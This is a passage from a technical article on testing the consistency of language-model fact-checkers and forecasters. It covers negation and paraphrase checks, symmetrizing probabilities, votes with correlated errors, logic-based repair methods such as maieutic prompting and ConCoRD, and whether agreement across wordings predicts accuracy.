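A vote between the claim and its negation would tie here, so the tester needs the probabilities. Symmetrization gives (0.65 + 0.20)/2, or about 0.42, which also means "false". For a single pair, symmetrization and the log-odds rule always reach the same verdict, because both favour whichever statement has the higher probability.

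Asking about negations need not require extra calls, because they can replace some of the paraphrases. Suppose each wording also shifts the log-odds by a random amount. Averaging four paraphrases halves the typical size of this random error but does not reduce *b*. A balanced set of two paraphrases and two negations reduces the random error just as much and also removes *b*. If negated wordings are less stable, the balanced set still removes *b* but has more random error than four paraphrases. For example, if the typical random error is 0.5 for a paraphrase and 1.0 for a negation, it is 0.40 for the balanced set and 0.25 for four paraphrases. The balanced set then has a lower average squared error only if *b* is larger than about 0.3 in either direction.

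### When the subtraction fails

The calculation assumes that the lean is the same for both forms. If it is *b*₁ for the claim and *b*₂ for the negation, half the difference equals

*t* + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/2

With *t* = −0.4, *b*₁ = 1.0 and *b*₂ = 0, the claim gets 0.65 and the negation gets 0.60. Half the difference in log-odds is +0.1, so the combined verdict is "true", which is wrong because *t* is negative. The tester can't detect this error from the two probabilities alone, because either an unbiased belief or a difference in lean can produce the same pair. To tell them apart, the tester needs some claims with known answers.

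A verifier that ignores "not" gives the negation the same log-odds as the claim, so half the difference is zero. The combined probability is then 0.5 for every claim, which at least shows that the two answers give no usable verdict. If the verifier only gives "not" too little weight, the result moves towards 0.5 but stays on the correct side of it.

Using claims with known answers, the tester can also check whether a single *b* fits. If it does, a true claim and a false claim that the verifier judges with equal strength should have the same complement discrepancy. A single *b* fits Qwen3-4B poorly, since the model's average signed discrepancy was much larger on supported AVeriTeC claims than on refuted ones.

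Two measures from Hasan and colleagues can serve as a second check. The first, yes-bias, is accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose right answer is "no". It ranges from 1 for a verifier that always outputs "yes" to −1 for one that always outputs "no". The second is the drop in accuracy when a question is negated. A constant *b* produces a yes-bias, but it should cause no drop under negation on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims of similar difficulty. A clear drop on such a set points to a fault that subtraction may not remove.

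### What symmetrization does to the Brier score

Let *y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The claim's Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². The negation's is (*q* − (1 − *y*))², which equals ((1 − *q*) − *y*)². The two wordings therefore give two estimates of the same outcome, *p* and 1 − *q*, and *R* is their average. Expanding the squares gives

[(*p* − *y*)² + (1 − *q* − *y*)²]/2 − (*R* − *y*)² = (*p* + *q* − 1)²/4 = *δ*²/4

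Symmetrization therefore lowers the average loss over both wordings by a quarter of the squared discrepancy, whether the claim is true or false. With answers of 0.70 and 0.45, the discrepancy *δ* is 0.15, so the average loss should fall by 0.0056.

| | Loss on the claim | Loss on the negation | Average | Loss after symmetrization | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.0900 | 0.2025 | 0.1463 | 0.1406 | 0.0056 |
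| Claim is false | 0.4900 | 0.3025 | 0.3963 | 0.3906 | 0.0056 |

The reduction can be larger for real claims. Imel and Qi measured an average absolute discrepancy of 0.33 on AVeriTeC. Because the average squared discrepancy is at least the square of the average discrepancy, symmetrizing those answers would lower the average loss by at least 0.027. For comparison, always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

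The same identity holds for two paraphrases, with the difference between their probabilities in place of *δ*. The reduction is proportional to the square of this difference, so doubling the difference quadruples it. Imel and Qi found larger differences between complementary statements than between paraphrases, so there was more disagreement for averaging to remove with complementary statements.

However, the comparison is with the average wording. On a single claim, symmetrization never gives a lower loss than the better wording, because *R* lies between the two estimates and one of them is always at least as close to the outcome. For example, if the claim in the table is true, the original wording's loss is 0.09 and the symmetrized loss is 0.14.

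Symmetrization can still have a lower average loss than either wording alone if the better wording varies from claim to claim. Take two true claims, one with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, the other with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1. Using only the claims or only the negations gives an average loss of 0.13. Symmetrization gives both claims a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.09. In general, symmetrization has the lowest average loss if the difference between the two wordings' average losses is less than half the average of *δ*². A tester who knows from labelled claims that one wording is much more reliable should use that wording or give it more weight.

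### When the combined answer feeds into the next prompt

Imel and Qi tested symmetrization in a simulated discussion among eight agents. In each of five rounds, every agent saw its own previous probability, those of four neighbours, and evidence that settled the question. The simulation covered six invented situations with two possible outcomes each. The table shows the Brier losses after the last round.

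| Model | Original wording | Opposite outcome | Average of the two | With a reminder | Symmetrized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.115 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.142 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.290 | 0.116 |

Symmetrization lowered the average loss for all three models but beat the better wording only for Gemma. The identity did not guarantee even the lower average, because each repaired probability changed the next round's prompts, and the repaired and unrepaired agents then answered different requests.

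The reminder to the models was that the probabilities of two complementary statements add up to 1. It needs one call per answer, whereas symmetrization needs two. In the final round it did better than symmetrization for Qwen and Llama, but over all five rounds its average loss was higher for every model. Imel and Qi also made two calls with the same wording at temperature zero and averaged the results, which changed nothing because the repeated answers were identical.

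These results apply most directly to systems that pass one verdict into a later prompt. If a fact-checker only checks each version of the claim separately, the guarantee still holds for the average, but not for the better wording.

### How much ten wordings are worth

Voting works well when errors are independent. If five independent verdicts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. Srikanth and colleagues describe example models that are all 80% accurate. Voting would raise accuracy to 94% for the model that is equally reliable on every problem. It would not help the model whose errors never depend on wording, because that model gets either all wordings of a problem right or all of them wrong.

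Voting can make the final verdict less accurate. If the verifier is right on only 40% of a claim's wordings, the majority of five independent verdicts is right 32% of the time.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of a vote's average when errors are correlated. If *n* votes have the same accuracy *A* and an average correlation of *ρ* between their correctness, the variance is

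*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Independent votes would have a variance of *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*. The correlated votes therefore carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective votes = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.6, the result is 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation | 3 wordings | 10 wordings | 100 wordings | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
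| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even separate language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

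*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 3.51 effective votes among ten models, so even a unanimous verdict counted as only 3.51 votes. Using other model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. A single verifier's verdicts on paraphrases of a claim probably share more errors, since the same model with the same knowledge judges every paraphrase.

A tester can estimate the correlation using Srikanth and colleagues' formula for the share of the variation in correctness that comes from paraphrasing. For paraphrases with the same average accuracy, the correlation is the remaining share. That remaining share was 69% in the earlier example, so ten paraphrases would be worth only 1.4 independent votes. The formula includes the verifier's accuracy, so the tester needs some claims with known answers.

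The effective number is less useful when the answers cover both claims and their negations. Acquiescence, the tendency to accept any statement, makes the verifier wrong on one form and right on the other, which lowers the correlation between its errors and can make it negative. If a verifier accepts everything, its errors on the two forms have a correlation of −1, but its answers contain no information about the claim.

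### Weighted votes

Votes from more reliable wordings can count for more. If the votes are independent, the best weight for each is the log-odds of its wording being right. A wording with 90% accuracy gets ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and one with 70% accuracy gets ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so one vote at 90% accuracy outweighs two at 70%.

These weights are valid only if a wording is equally accurate on true and false claims, and an acquiescent verifier is more accurate on true ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of true claims and 45% of false ones. The answer "true" should add ln(0.95/0.45) = 0.75 to the claim's log-odds. The answer "false" should subtract ln(0.55/0.05) = 2.40, because this verifier rarely rejects a true claim. The tester can therefore correct for acquiescence without negating the claim, but has to estimate both rates on claims already known to be true or false.

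Adding the weights of paraphrases can greatly overstate certainty. If half of the claims are true, one "true" from this verifier raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.68. Ten independent "true" answers would raise it to 0.999. But if the verifier always gives all ten paraphrases the same answer, the probability should stay at 0.68.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared combination rules on 39 datasets labelled by people. They found that the winning share of a majority vote was underconfident when treated as a probability. A four-to-one split gives 0.80, but would justify 0.98 if the five voters were independent and each 80% accurate. They found that Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without known answers, was overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence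 and actual accuracy was 12.0 percentage points for the majority vote and 13.6 for Dawid–Skene.

Singer and colleagues also combined answers from several language models. The figures in their text and table differ, but in both, Dawid–Skene was worse calibrated than the majority vote. Their theory assumes that voters err independently given the true answer, and rewordings of one claim violate that assumption. If the rewordings all produce the same error, Dawid–Skene could rate them all as reliable.

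Recalibrating on labelled claims helps. *Temperature scaling* fits one number that makes all the combined probabilities more or less extreme without changing the verdicts. On the human datasets, it reduced Dawid–Skene's gap from 13.6 to 5.9 points, but reduced the majority vote's gap only from 12.0 to 10.6.

### Repair by logical constraints

A tester can also ask about related statements and look for the set of truth values that best fits all the answers. Programs called MaxSAT solvers can find this set. Each answer and each logical rule has a weight, and the solver finds the truth values that agree with the answers and rules that have the greatest total weight.

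Given only a claim and its exact negation, the solver has to accept one and reject the other, so it picks the one with the higher probability, which is the same verdict symmetrization gives. The method can give a different verdict only when it also includes other statements that bear on the claim.

Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) generated those statements with GPT-3 in *Maieutic Prompting*. GPT-3 first writes explanations of why the claim might be true and why it might be false. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", one explanation for "false" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The system keeps an explanation if GPT-3 gives opposite verdicts on it and its negation. Otherwise, GPT-3 writes further explanations of why that explanation might be true or false, and the system drops branches that still end in a contradiction.

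The strength of belief in an explanation depends on both forms:

(*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*)

*p* and *q* are the probabilities of "true" for the explanation and its negation, respectively. A solver then combines these weights with the links between the explanations and the claim. The system would reject an explanation with *p* = 0.65 and *q* = 0.80 because GPT-3 accepts both the explanation and its negation, even though subtracting the log-odds would yield a verdict.

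The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of true/false questions. The sampled vote is the most common answer across several lines of reasoning.

| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Sampled vote | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

CREAK, which tests claims about named people, places and things, is the closest to fact-checking. The sampled vote used more explanations than the 18 that maieutic prompting could generate, so the gain did not come from having more explanations. But the two methods did not use the same number of calls, because maieutic prompting also needs calls to check each explanation and its negation. It also used a second model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another. The scores therefore measure the whole system, run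 with a 2022 model, rather than the negation check alone.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a related system called ConCoRD. It leaves the original model unchanged and uses a second model to estimate how the original model's answers are related. In the paper's opening example, a model accepts that sparrows are birds and that birds have feet, yet denies that sparrows have feet.

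Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a sparrow is a bird" and 0.4 to "a sparrow has feet", and the second model gives 90% confidence that the first statement implies the second. ConCoRD scores each combination of accepted and rejected statements by multiplying the odds of the accepted ones. If a combination accepts the first statement but rejects the second, ConCoRD also multiplies its score by 0.1, which is one minus the confidence in the implication.

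| Is a bird | Has feet | Score |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 9 × 0.67 = 6.0 |
| true | false | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 |
| false | true | 0.67 |
| false | false | 1.0 |

Accepting both scores highest, so ConCoRD changes the answer about feet. The procedure can also spread an error. If the model wrongly gives 0.9 to "a bat is a bird" and 0.4 to "a bat lays eggs", the same numbers lead to the conclusion that bats lay eggs.

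Mitchell and colleagues tested two sizes of Macaw, a question-answering model, on 12,636 simple facts. They scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and suits data in which most correct answers are "no".

| Macaw model | F1: original | F1: ConCoRD | F1: hand-collected rules | Consistency: original | Consistency: ConCoRD | Consistency: hand-collected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
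| Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| 3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.871 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

For the smaller model, Large, the hand-collected rules made the answers more consistent than ConCoRD's estimated rules did, but less accurate as measured by F1. ConCoRD also raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, by 5 percentage points.

ConCoRD has a setting that balances the model's original answers against consistency. At one extreme it keeps every answer, and at the other it ignores the model's confidence and uses only the agreement between answers. The best value varied between tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues chose it using questions with known answers. A tester without such questions has no reliable way to choose the value.

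### Better consistency without better forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes ArbitrageForecaster, which uses the betting measure of inconsistency to correct a forecaster's probabilities. It asks the forecaster about a question and a logically related one, replaces both probabilities with the consistent pair that is most profitable for the trader, and reports the new probability for the original question. For a question and its negation, the log-odds of the new probability are half the difference between the two original log-odds, so 0.70 and 0.45 give 0.63, as found earlier.

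*Logarithmic loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The repair lowers the average of this loss over the question and its negation by half the trader's guaranteed profit, whatever happens. In the example, the reduction is 0.012. This is the logarithmic counterpart of the Brier result.

With GPT-4o-mini as the forecaster, the repair improved consistency on the checks it used, most of all on negation. Applying it repeatedly improved consistency further. But it did not reliably improve forecasting accuracy or consistency on other checks.

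The guarantee allows for this because it covers the average loss on a question and its negation, whereas a forecasting test normally scores only the original question. If GPT-4o-mini was already more accurate on the original wording, averaging in its answer to the negation could make its forecast worse. The paper also notes that a forecaster that gives 0.5 to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

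Repairing a forecaster's answers does not guarantee that they will be consistent. Suppose the forecaster gives a question a probability of 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. Repairing the first answer with the second gives about 0.55, while repairing the second with the third gives about 0.65, so the repaired answers still disagree. A tester can avoid this by choosing one set of versions in advance and deriving every answer from that set.

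Repetition also takes many model calls. Each further round of repair needs repaired answers to both the question and its negation, so four rounds take 16 calls unless the system reuses earlier answers.

### Asking the model to settle the disagreement

Raj and colleagues proposed Ask-to-Choose in 2023. A language model writes paraphrases of a question, and the tested model answers them. The tested model is then given a list of its own answers, plus "don't know", and picks the option that seems most correct.

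Raj and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 47% on TruthfulQA. That figure is the relative rise in StableVicuna-13B's BLEURT score, which rates how closely an answer resembles reference answers, from 43.1 to 63.4. The model's score for words shared with the reference answers rose only from 40.1 to 44.2, and its consistency, measured by how often one answer implied another, fell from 24.9 to 10.3. For OpenAI's text-davinci-003, consistency rose from 35.5 to 84.4, but the BLEURT score rose by only 1.6 points and the word-overlap score fell by 1.1. Ask-to-Choose takes six calls per question, and the comparison does not show what a simple vote would achieve with six calls.

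*Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with *self-consistency*, using nearly the same amount of computation for each. Self-consistency samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. In the paper's method, a model also answers the same question repeatedly, but when a new answer differs from the current majority, the model analyses the difference and adds advice to a checklist, which becomes part of the next prompt. The table shows the results averaged over four models and four sets of reasoning problems.

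| Method | Calls | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 77.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 81.3% |
| Self-consistency | 20 | 81.6% |
| Mirror-Consistency | 19 | 82.3% |

The first nine extra calls added about 4 points and the next ten only 0.3, as we would expect if the answers shared many errors. With 19 calls, Mirror-Consistency beat 20-call self-consistency in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and lost in three. But Mirror-Consistency is slower, because each prompt depends on the previous answer, while the calls in self-consistency can all run at once.

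Neither method reworded the question, so these results do not show how paraphrases or negations would compare with the same amount of compute. The gains were generally larger on arithmetic than on general-knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that reflection can correct an arithmetic slip more easily than it can make up for gaps in a model's knowledge, which would make reflection less useful for checking facts.

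## Does agreement across wordings track accuracy?

A tester who trusts a verdict because it stayed the same when the claim was reworded assumes that this verifier is right more often on claims where its verdicts agree than on claims where they differ. Someone who picks the more consistent of two models assumes instead that consistent models are more accurate. Either assumption can be true without the other. The next table shows two invented verifiers, each tested on 100 claims in several wordings.

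| Verifier | Overall accuracy | Claims with unanimous verdicts | Right when unanimous | Right when split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 70 | 97% | 73% |
| Y | 70% | 90 | 74% | 30% |

For both verifiers, unanimous verdicts are more likely to be correct than split ones. But Y is much less accurate than X despite being more consistent, and its unanimous verdicts are hardly more reliable than X's split ones.

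### What unanimity is worth

Suppose a verifier checks several wordings of each of 100 claims, and its most common verdict across wordings is right for 75 of them. Suppose also that all wordings agree for 60 of those 75 claims (80%) and for 10 of the other 25 (40%). Then 60 of the 70 unanimous verdicts are right (86%), compared with 15 of the 30 split ones (50%).

The odds that the verifier's verdict is right start at 3 to 1. Unanimity doubles them to 6 to 1, or 86%, because it is twice as common among right verdicts as among wrong ones. A split cuts the odds to a third, 1 to 1, because 60% of wrong verdicts are split, compared with 20% of right ones. If the same rates hold on harder claims, where the verifier is right only half the time, unanimous verdicts are right 67% of the time and split ones 25%. A tester therefore can't assume that the 86% applies to a different set of claims.

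The value of unanimity depends heavily on the share of wrong verdicts that are also unanimous. The next table varies that share and keeps everything else the same. For AUROC, a tie between a right and a wrong verdict counts as half.

| Wrong verdicts that are unanimous | Right when unanimous | Right when split | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 40% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 86% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 75% | 75% | 0.50 |
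| 90% | 73% | 86% | 0.45 |

In the third row, unanimity carries no information. In the last, a tester would do better to trust the split verdicts.

### Agreement across paraphrases

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks. The table shows how well three signals separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC and averaged over the models.

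| Benchmark | Agreement across paraphrases | Agreement when repeating one wording | Stability under added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
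| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

On SimpleQA, which is close to fact-checking in subject matter, right answers had more agreement across paraphrases than wrong ones in about three out of four comparisons. On the statistics questions, paraphrase agreement was barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Paraphrasing also did slightly worse than repeating the question on all six benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.03. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrases, since a language model often writes them and can change the meaning by accident. A model that can answer the original question correctly may then give a different answer to the altered one, and the tester would mistake the difference for a contradiction. Checking the paraphrases carefully might close the gap, but the averages can't show whether it would.

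The two benchmarks with the lowest scores are both multiple-choice. Their scores may be low because guesses agree by chance more often when there are few options. If a model guesses at random on three wordings, all three guesses match 6% of the time with four options and 25% of the time with two. With a hundred plausible answers, as for a question about a name or a date, they almost never match. A verifier that can only answer "true" or "false" is the most prone to chance agreement, so 0.77 may be optimistic for fact-checking. Adding wordings makes chance agreement less likely, since five random guesses between two options all match only 6% of the time.

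How well agreement tracks accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by the models' average accuracy and average stability. On the statistics benchmark, the models answered a sizeable group of questions wrongly but consistently. On most SimpleQA questions, they were wrong and kept changing their answers. Checking for agreement helps detect errors like those on SimpleQA, but it makes consistent errors look reliable.

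Individual models differed widely from the averages. On the statistics questions, paraphrase agreement had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.70 for GPT-4.1, but 0.42 for Mistral Large. The AUROC was below 0.5 for five of the 16 models, although some of those values are close enough to 0.5 to be due to chance. Larger Llama and Mistral models generally showed a stronger link between stability and accuracy, which is some reason to expect a stronger link in current models.

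Even where agreement ranks answers well, it is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right. A verifier that gives the same verdict on nine wordings out of ten does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, the average gap between paraphrase agreement and actual accuracy was 41 percentage points, because most of the models failed most of the questions but often gave the same answer across paraphrases.

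### Adding context instead of rewording

The last column of the table shows Wu and colleagues' own method, *Cross-Contextual Consistency*, or C3. It keeps the question unchanged and adds a sentence before it that is on the same topic but gives no information about the answer. For example, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" comes before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The researchers collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with such sentences added, then measured how far the two sets differed, with a smaller difference giving a higher score.

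C3 beat paraphrase agreement by 0.05 to 0.09. It adds a sentence to the question without rewording it, so there is no risk of a careless paraphrase changing the question's meaning, but the added sentence could still hint at the answer. Wu and colleagues checked for this by comparing the number of correct answers with and without the added sentences on the statistics benchmark. They found no consistent rise or fall across 26 models, which rules out a general bias, though some individual sentences may still have helped or hurt.

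The score can fail to detect random guessing because it only compares the two sets of answers with each other. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over four options in both conditions would, in principle, show no shift. With only 30 answers per condition, random guesses will differ by chance, which lowers the score and partly hides this weakness. Testers who use a similar score should also check how much the answers vary within each condition.

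None of the six benchmarks requires the model to give a verdict on a claim. The method would be easy to adapt to fact-checking, for instance by putting "National road statistics usually appear once a year" before the claim about Norwegian road deaths, but the AUROCs above may not hold for that task.

### What rephrasing costs, and why it works at all

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, found much higher AUROCs on multiple-choice questions, so the format alone can't explain the poor results on statistics. They tested Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on three sets of questions. Each model reworded each question ten times and gave its most probable answer to each rewording. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the ten answers as the confidence.

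The study compared four styles of rewording: swapping in synonyms, changing the sentence structure, rewriting freely, and expanding the question with detail. AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.95, depending on the model, the questions and the style. Expansion and synonyms gave the best results overall.

Agreement across rewordings had a higher AUROC than the probability that the model internally assigns to its answer, in all nine combinations of model and question set. This comparison is more informative than the paper's headline one, which uses a baseline that is 100% confident in every answer. Beating that baseline is not much of an achievement, because equal scores can't rank answers and so always give an AUROC of 0.5.

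However, rewording also made the answers worse. Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 74% to 60% with expansion. Llama 2 7B's fell from 67% to 41% on an easier set. The new mistakes probably come with split votes, which makes them easy to flag, so a method's AUROC can rise partly because the method adds errors that are easy to spot. The internal probability had the better Brier score, which takes the lost accuracy into account, in seven of the nine combinations.

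Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question, and one of their examples supports this. The original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The right option is saliva, and two of the wrong options begin with "Enzymes". The expanded version asks about changes "through enzyme secretion", which points the model towards those two. A tester can avoid the loss of accuracy by taking the verdict from the original wording and using the other wordings only to check it.

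The paper also offers an explanation of why agreement should carry information. Suppose the model is choosing between answers A and B, and *g* is its log-odds for A on an average wording. Each rewording adds a random amount *e*, and the model answers A whenever *g* + *e* is above zero. If *e* follows a logistic distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1, then

share of rewordings answered A = 1/(1 + e^(−*g*))

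where the e on the right is the base of natural logarithms. The right-hand side is also the probability that the model itself gives to A. Counting the answers to many rewordings therefore recovers the model's own confidence, even when the operator doesn't reveal it.

With *g* = 2, the model answers A on 88% of rewordings, and it answers A on all ten of a set of ten rewordings 28% of the time. With *g* = 4, the figures are 98% and 83%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether A is right. If the account is correct, rewording measures how strongly the model favors its answer, and a model that strongly favors a false answer will usually give it for every rewording. Yang and colleagues prove the result only for questions with two possible answers, but the random shifts in their experiments were often close to the distribution they assume.

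### When rewording finds what repetition misses

Rewording a question can expose an error that repeating it does not. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is 3691 a prime number?" The number is prime, but the model answered "no" every time it was asked, and claimed that 3691 was divisible by 7 and 13, or by 7 and 19. The same model answered "yes" to "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and also answered two other rewordings correctly.

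SAC3 automates this check. A language model writes several equivalent questions and discards any that it judges to have a different meaning. The model under test answers them, and a language model then compares each question-answer pair with the original pair. It compares pairs, not just answers, because "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is the share of pairs that don't match the original. The full method also asks a second model the questions and adds those mismatches to the score.

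Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.970 on two sets of yes/no questions. On two sets of open questions they report 0.880 and 0.772, which are 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than the scores from repeating the question. These headline figures don't separate the effect of rewording from the effect of consulting another model.

The yes/no questions are the closest these experiments come to a verdict on a claim, but one of the two sets is a weak test. It contains 500 questions about whether a number is prime, and every number is prime, so the right answer is always "yes" and the wrong answers that the method has to detect are all "no". If a model answered "yes" to every question, its answers would conflict with all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, giving an AUROC of 1 even if it could not tell whether a number is prime. Including numbers that are not prime would remove this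 shortcut. A test of a fact-checking model needs both true and false claims for the same reason.

The 3691 example is compatible with Wu and colleagues' averages. Some errors occur with only one wording, and rewording the claim is the only way to find them. But automatic paraphrases also produce false alarms, which may outweigh the extra errors found over a whole benchmark.

In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) manually prepared paraphrases of factual questions to reduce the risk of false alarms. They combined consistency with other signals to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, and their predictions clearly beat the baselines on five models. Because they combined several signals, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the paraphrases.

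### Agreement between repeated answers

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) tests the underlying assumption without changing the wording. The most practical form of this *consistency hypothesis* is that a correct answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than an incorrect answer does.

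They collected 30 answers to each query, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured how many words the answers shared. The hypothesis held on average for all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarization and writing database queries. When used to score single answers, similarity had an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA (questions about supplied passages) and 0.80 on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). Asking the model whether its answer was true gave much lower AUROCs, 0.59 on CoQA and 0.68 on TriviaQA.

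A fact-checker should probably expect a smaller difference between correct and incorrect answers. At a temperature of 1.5, a model can produce garbled answers that are both wrong and unlike any others, which makes them easy to identify. Xiao and colleagues found a smaller difference when they kept the temperature at 0.25, which is consistent with this explanation.

The hypothesis is also easier to confirm for a group of questions than for a single question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the researchers had to pool five or six questions at a time for 60% of the groups to show a significant difference. Their test treats every pair of answers as separate evidence, although each answer appears in 29 pairs, so it probably overstates how certain these differences are.

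For models that reason at length, agreement combined with the model's stated confidence may predict accuracy much better than agreement alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models and the tasks in each field.

| Field | Agreement among 8 answers | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Both combined, 2 answers |
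|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.749 |

The average of agreement and stated confidence from two answers predicted accuracy better than agreement alone among eight. The two signals seem to catch different errors. Agreement predicted accuracy least well on history and law, where its AUROCs were 0.666 and 0.668 even with eight answers.

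Wu and colleagues got very different results for stated confidence, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54. Their main comparison left out most of the models that reason heavily, and their prompts were different, so either could explain the gap. A tester should measure stated confidence on the verifier in question before relying on or dismissing it.

### Negation as a predictor

None of the paraphrase experiments above negated the question. When a verifier calls both a claim and its exact negation true, or both false, its accuracy on that pair is 50%. Its accuracy on the pairs it judges consistently is still an open question.

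If *i* is the share of pairs that contradict each other and *w* the share with both verdicts wrong, then

accuracy on consistent pairs = (1 − *i* − *w*)/(1 − *i*)

Ghosh and colleagues published accuracy and consistency for true/false claims, from which both shares follow through the error formula given earlier.

| Model and data | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Accuracy on inconsistent pairs |
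|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, Freebase | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, Freebase | 91% | 95% | 50% |
| Gemma-2B, FEVER | 73% | 74% | 50% |

These verdicts on claims are closer to fact-checking than the question-answering results above. For Llama2-13B, using negation to keep only the consistent pairs would have removed nearly every error while setting aside 19% of the pairs. For Gemma-2B, the same filter raised accuracy by only one point, because almost all of the model's errors were consistent.

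The Freebase results probably overstate how well the method works, because the evidence contained the true fact. The FEVER result comes from only one small model. Still, the difference between the rows is a good reason for testers to try negation on the kind of claims they work with.

### Are more consistent models more accurate?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* addresses the second question, about whole models, by comparing forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers measured each forecaster's inconsistency on ten logical checks and its Brier score on questions with known outcomes. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

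One set of questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 242 of them passed the quality checks. The other set consisted of 1,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles. The outcomes fell between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency, measured by the betting profit, and its Brier score. A positive number means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

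| Check | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" against A and B separately | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only one check, on one set of questions, had a correlation above 0.9. This conditional-probability check tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, equals the probability that both happen. It is harder to pass by accident than the negation check. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The conditional check also did well on the news questions, so its high correlation is unlikely to be due only to chance among many results.

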